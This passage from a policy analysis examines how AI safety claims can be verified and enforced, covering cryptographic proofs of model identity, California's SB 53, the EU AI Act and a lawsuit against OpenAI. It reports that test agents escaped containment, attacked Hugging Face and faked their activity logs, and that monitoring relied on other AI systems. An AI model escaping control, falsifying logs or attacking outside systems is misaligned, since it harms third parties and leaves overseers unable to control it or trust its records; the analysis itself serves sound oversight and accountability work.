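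Some safeguards are also outside the model. A filter is often a second model with its own weights, and Song leaves such filters to a separate commitment. Rules about who may use a dangerous capability, and staff reviews of suspicious accounts, are harder still to cover, because a hash can record a written rule but not whether anybody follows it.

### What companies can use now

The table separates methods that people have used on commercial services from those that researchers have only demonstrated.

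| Method | What it connects | Reported cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A service's answers and a reference copy's | Under $1 per audit | Used on commercial services |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A test result and hashed weights | About 48 times the GPU price | Prototype, 8 billion parameters |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | An answer and committed weights | 72–94 times normal GPU time | Prototype, 400 billion parameters |
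| Sable (Solberg) | A whole reply and committed weights | 41–50 times normal running time | Prototype, 32 billion parameters |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | An answer, weights and hidden settings, within a tolerance | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | Preprint, with that proof on 0.6 billion parameters |

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, already sells hardware attestation that it claims proves exactly which model is running. But noze says that the best evidence most companies can show an auditor today is a log of requests, and that Amazon's Bedrock service leaves this logging off by default. Even when a company keeps such a log, it is only the company's own declaration.

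FlashProve is not yet ready for commercial use. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. There were no plans to use it at Anthropic or other laboratories when it came out, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

Anthropic has separately described servers that must pass a security check before they can decrypt data, to prevent theft of its weights and protect its users' privacy. In a scheme it published with Pattern Labs in 2025, which it called "just a sketch", another server releases decryption keys only if a machine's software matches an approved hash. If an outsider ran that server, the company could not start an unapproved model on those machines. This would be physical prevention, like the second lock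 on the weapons stores in Krajina. But the company could still run a copy of the weights on other machines.

### What a perfect match leaves open

A valid proof covers only the answer it comes with, so it does not show that the company runs no other model elsewhere. This is the completeness problem again. A law could require a proof with every answer, so that even one answer without a proof would be a violation, like an untagged missile under a treaty. Customers could enforce that rule for the answers they receive, but not for a company's internal use of an untested model, because only its employees would see those answers.

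To find undeclared models, inspectors would need to account for the computers that could run them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes equipment for this purpose that rival states could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes.

Even if inspectors could account for every computer, the proofs would not improve the original test. If an enclave had run the 2024 tests in which Anthropic left out basic techniques, it would still have attested the results without error, and every customer could have confirmed they were using the model that passed.

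## When a published safety claim becomes a legal claim

A cryptographic proof can show which model answered a customer, but it doesn't penalize a company for lying about how safe the model was. Courts and regulators can impose that penalty and still leave the deployment decision to the company. Most businesses already choose what to sell and are liable if the label is false. In the deterrence inequality, legal liability for false safety claims raises L, the loss from a punished breach, and q, the chance that punishment follows detection. It may also raise p, the chance of detection, because a state can demand records that a company would not hand over voluntarily.

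### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first American law to require AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards follow and how they manage risks from internal use. Ignoring a framework, which used to break only a voluntary promise, is now illegal.

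When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so letting only the company's own engineers use an untested model doesn't count as deployment. For internal use, the company must instead send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

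The company can still rewrite its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In principle, it could weaken a rule on the first of the month, release a model on the second and publish the change on the 31st. But the report that accompanies the release must describe the steps the company took to fulfil its framework, which might reveal the change.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so if OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, the exemption might cover what the company said about its compliance in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The exemption does not cover a failure to comply with the framework.

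A company may redact what it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must normally describe and justify the redactions, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had no right to disclose redactions in its pilot review at OpenAI.

A company also may not stop a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punish one who does. A covered employee who knew about a skipped test could therefore go to the state without first telling OpenAI, a step Apollo's terms with OpenAI would require. But late amendments narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

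The penalty is the law's weakest part. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts it at up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. Suppose a company gains $50 million by releasing a model a month before it has finished the tests it promised. Even if it were certain to receive the maximum penalty for one violation, it would not be deterred, because it would still be $49 million ahead. The state would have to prove at least 50 violations to cancel the gain. Damage to the company's reputation might cost more than the fine.

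Nobody can use SB 53 to block a release. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this limit, arguing that requiring disclosure leaves more room for experimentation than requiring approval before deployment.

### Brussels, New York and Illinois

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, access to the model itself, including its source code. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

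The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so the company still makes the first decision. Taking a model off the European market also wouldn't stop an American company from using it in its own laboratory. But the fines are much larger, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hypothetical company had a turnover of $20 billion, it could face a fine of $600 million for its $50 million gain. About an 8 per cent chance of being fined would then be enough to deter it. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

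New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

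Illinois passed a law in mid-2026 based on those of New York and California, according to KPMG (2026). The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit starting in 2028. An auditor could look for things the company left out of its published account, but would face the same limits as any outside assessor.

| Law | Who can demand evidence | Whether anyone can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The emergency services office receives set reports; the Attorney General can investigate and sue | Not under this law |
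| EU AI Act | The Commission, including access to the model | The Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office and the Attorney General | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An auditor, once a year from 2028 | Not through the audit |

KPMG warns that the federal government could challenge or override some of the state laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models, although it has no comparable law of its own.

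### The attack that nobody had to report

California's law had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

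SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

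The law also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing for hacking, so the state could have argued that the clause applied. But the state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is harder to show for an intrusion into one company's systems.

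OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The amendment would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack, so the amendment would fill the gap that attack exposed, but perhaps not gaps exposed by later incidents.

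Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in this claim, and nobody can know how officials would have applied the bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said of SB 53 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

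### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds at the top, both general laws that long predate modern AI.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. For his public nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild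 West* (2026), he says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta does not need to show that the attack met SB 53's threshold to argue that OpenAI deceived or endangered the public. SB 53 is not one of the two grounds, but it could still matter because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. According to Bonta, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from breaking out. It also said it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's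 resources. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

Some of Bonta's evidence is weaker than it looks. He complains that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models while it experiments on them, but OpenAI's framework openly describes such tests, so running them is hardly deceptive. The allegations about monitoring and containment are stronger, because a model without its usual protections needs both.

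The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A court would need to know what OpenAI counts as losing control and how many tests it ran. Eighty cases in 1,000 tests would be a failure rate of 8 per cent, but in ten million tests the rate would be below 0.001 per cent.

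OpenAI could not have known about incidents that happened after it gave its assurances. Those incidents matter more for the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger to the public and would exist even if OpenAI had promised nothing. For that claim, however, Bonta has to persuade a court that public nuisance law applies to experiments inside a company.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. He said the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

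Some evidence suggests the problem is common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar nonprofits told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. Its being common may be a good argument for wider regulation, but it is a poor defence against a charge of deception, because if the whole industry knew that containment was unreliable, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about what it promised.

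No court has ruled on any of the allegations. A week after the suit, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated them in his newsletter, but mentioned no new filing from either side.

Bonta wants an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. If he wins one, the state will have more control over OpenAI under this older law than under SB 53, because a court can punish a company that disobeys its order.

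He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. Giving up profits is close to what Iklé called restoration. If the hypothetical company that gained $50 million had to return it and pay $1 million more, the chance of punishment would still have to be about 98 per cent to deter it.

Bonta asks for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and $5 billion if it counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled.

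### What a subpoena can reach

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. The recipient can object, but a court can order it to comply and punish it for refusing. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can also demand the other's internal records and question its employees under oath. Lying under oath is a crime, whereas an employee who lies to an embedded assessor might lose their job.

The difference matters most for questions that a company would rather not discuss. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only what happened between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of its security failures or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good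 but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". The answer largely determines whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive.

States began to demand that answer in August. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This was a sensible first step, because records can disappear before a court asks for them. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Bonta issued his own in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

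Bonta is not satisfied with what he received, which he describes as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. He also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's public reply does not address this charge in detail, though the company may have had legal grounds for withholding some material. If Bonta's description is accurate, the subpoena had produced less useful evidence by November than METR and Redwood had obtained by agreement in August.

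A court could change that, though slowly. METR and Redwood published their report about six weeks after the attack, while Bonta sued after four months and had still not seen the internal records he wanted. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The two sides could spend many more months arguing over which documents OpenAI must produce. A court can use those documents to penalize a past deployment decision, but it will seldom get them in time to influence the next one.

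Courts can protect trade secrets, so a lawsuit may not make all the evidence public. But a judge can let the other side's lawyers read a confidential document while barring them from publishing it, and those lawyers would have good reason to look for mistakes in OpenAI's account. At Anthropic, by contrast, nobody who disagreed with METR's interpretation could read the redacted evidence behind it. OpenAI could still withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, which might include some of the most candid discussion of what its public statements meant.

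### Whether companies will promise less

Liability may lead companies to promise and disclose less. A developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing training after a bad test result can hardly break that promise, so lawyers would favour such wording. OpenAI announced in September that it would disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, and Bonta has since used OpenAI's disclosures against it. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less.

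One reply is that some laws require the promise. A large developer in California cannot escape liability by publishing no framework, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because it holds developers to their commitments. This reply is incomplete because SB 53 determines which subjects a framework must cover but, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly, sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The developer that "may consider" pausing could therefore comply fully.

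The objection is weaker against laws that impose duties whatever a company promises. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company cannot avoid a nuisance claim by saying less about safety. The drawback of such laws is that an official or a judge has to decide how much safety is enough.

There is little evidence yet of how companies respond. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which is what the objection predicts. But Anthropic's argument for dropping it was about competitors, and there is no sign that liability played a part. If competition was the real reason, a law binding every developer to the same promise would make that promise easier to keep. This may also be why OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

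A state can also bargain for a promise when a company needs its cooperation. California Attorney General Bonta spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". A year later he sued OpenAI for putting growth ahead of safety. A promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce unless it comes with specific duties, because a court can much more easily establish whether a monitor was switched on than whether a company cared enough about safety.
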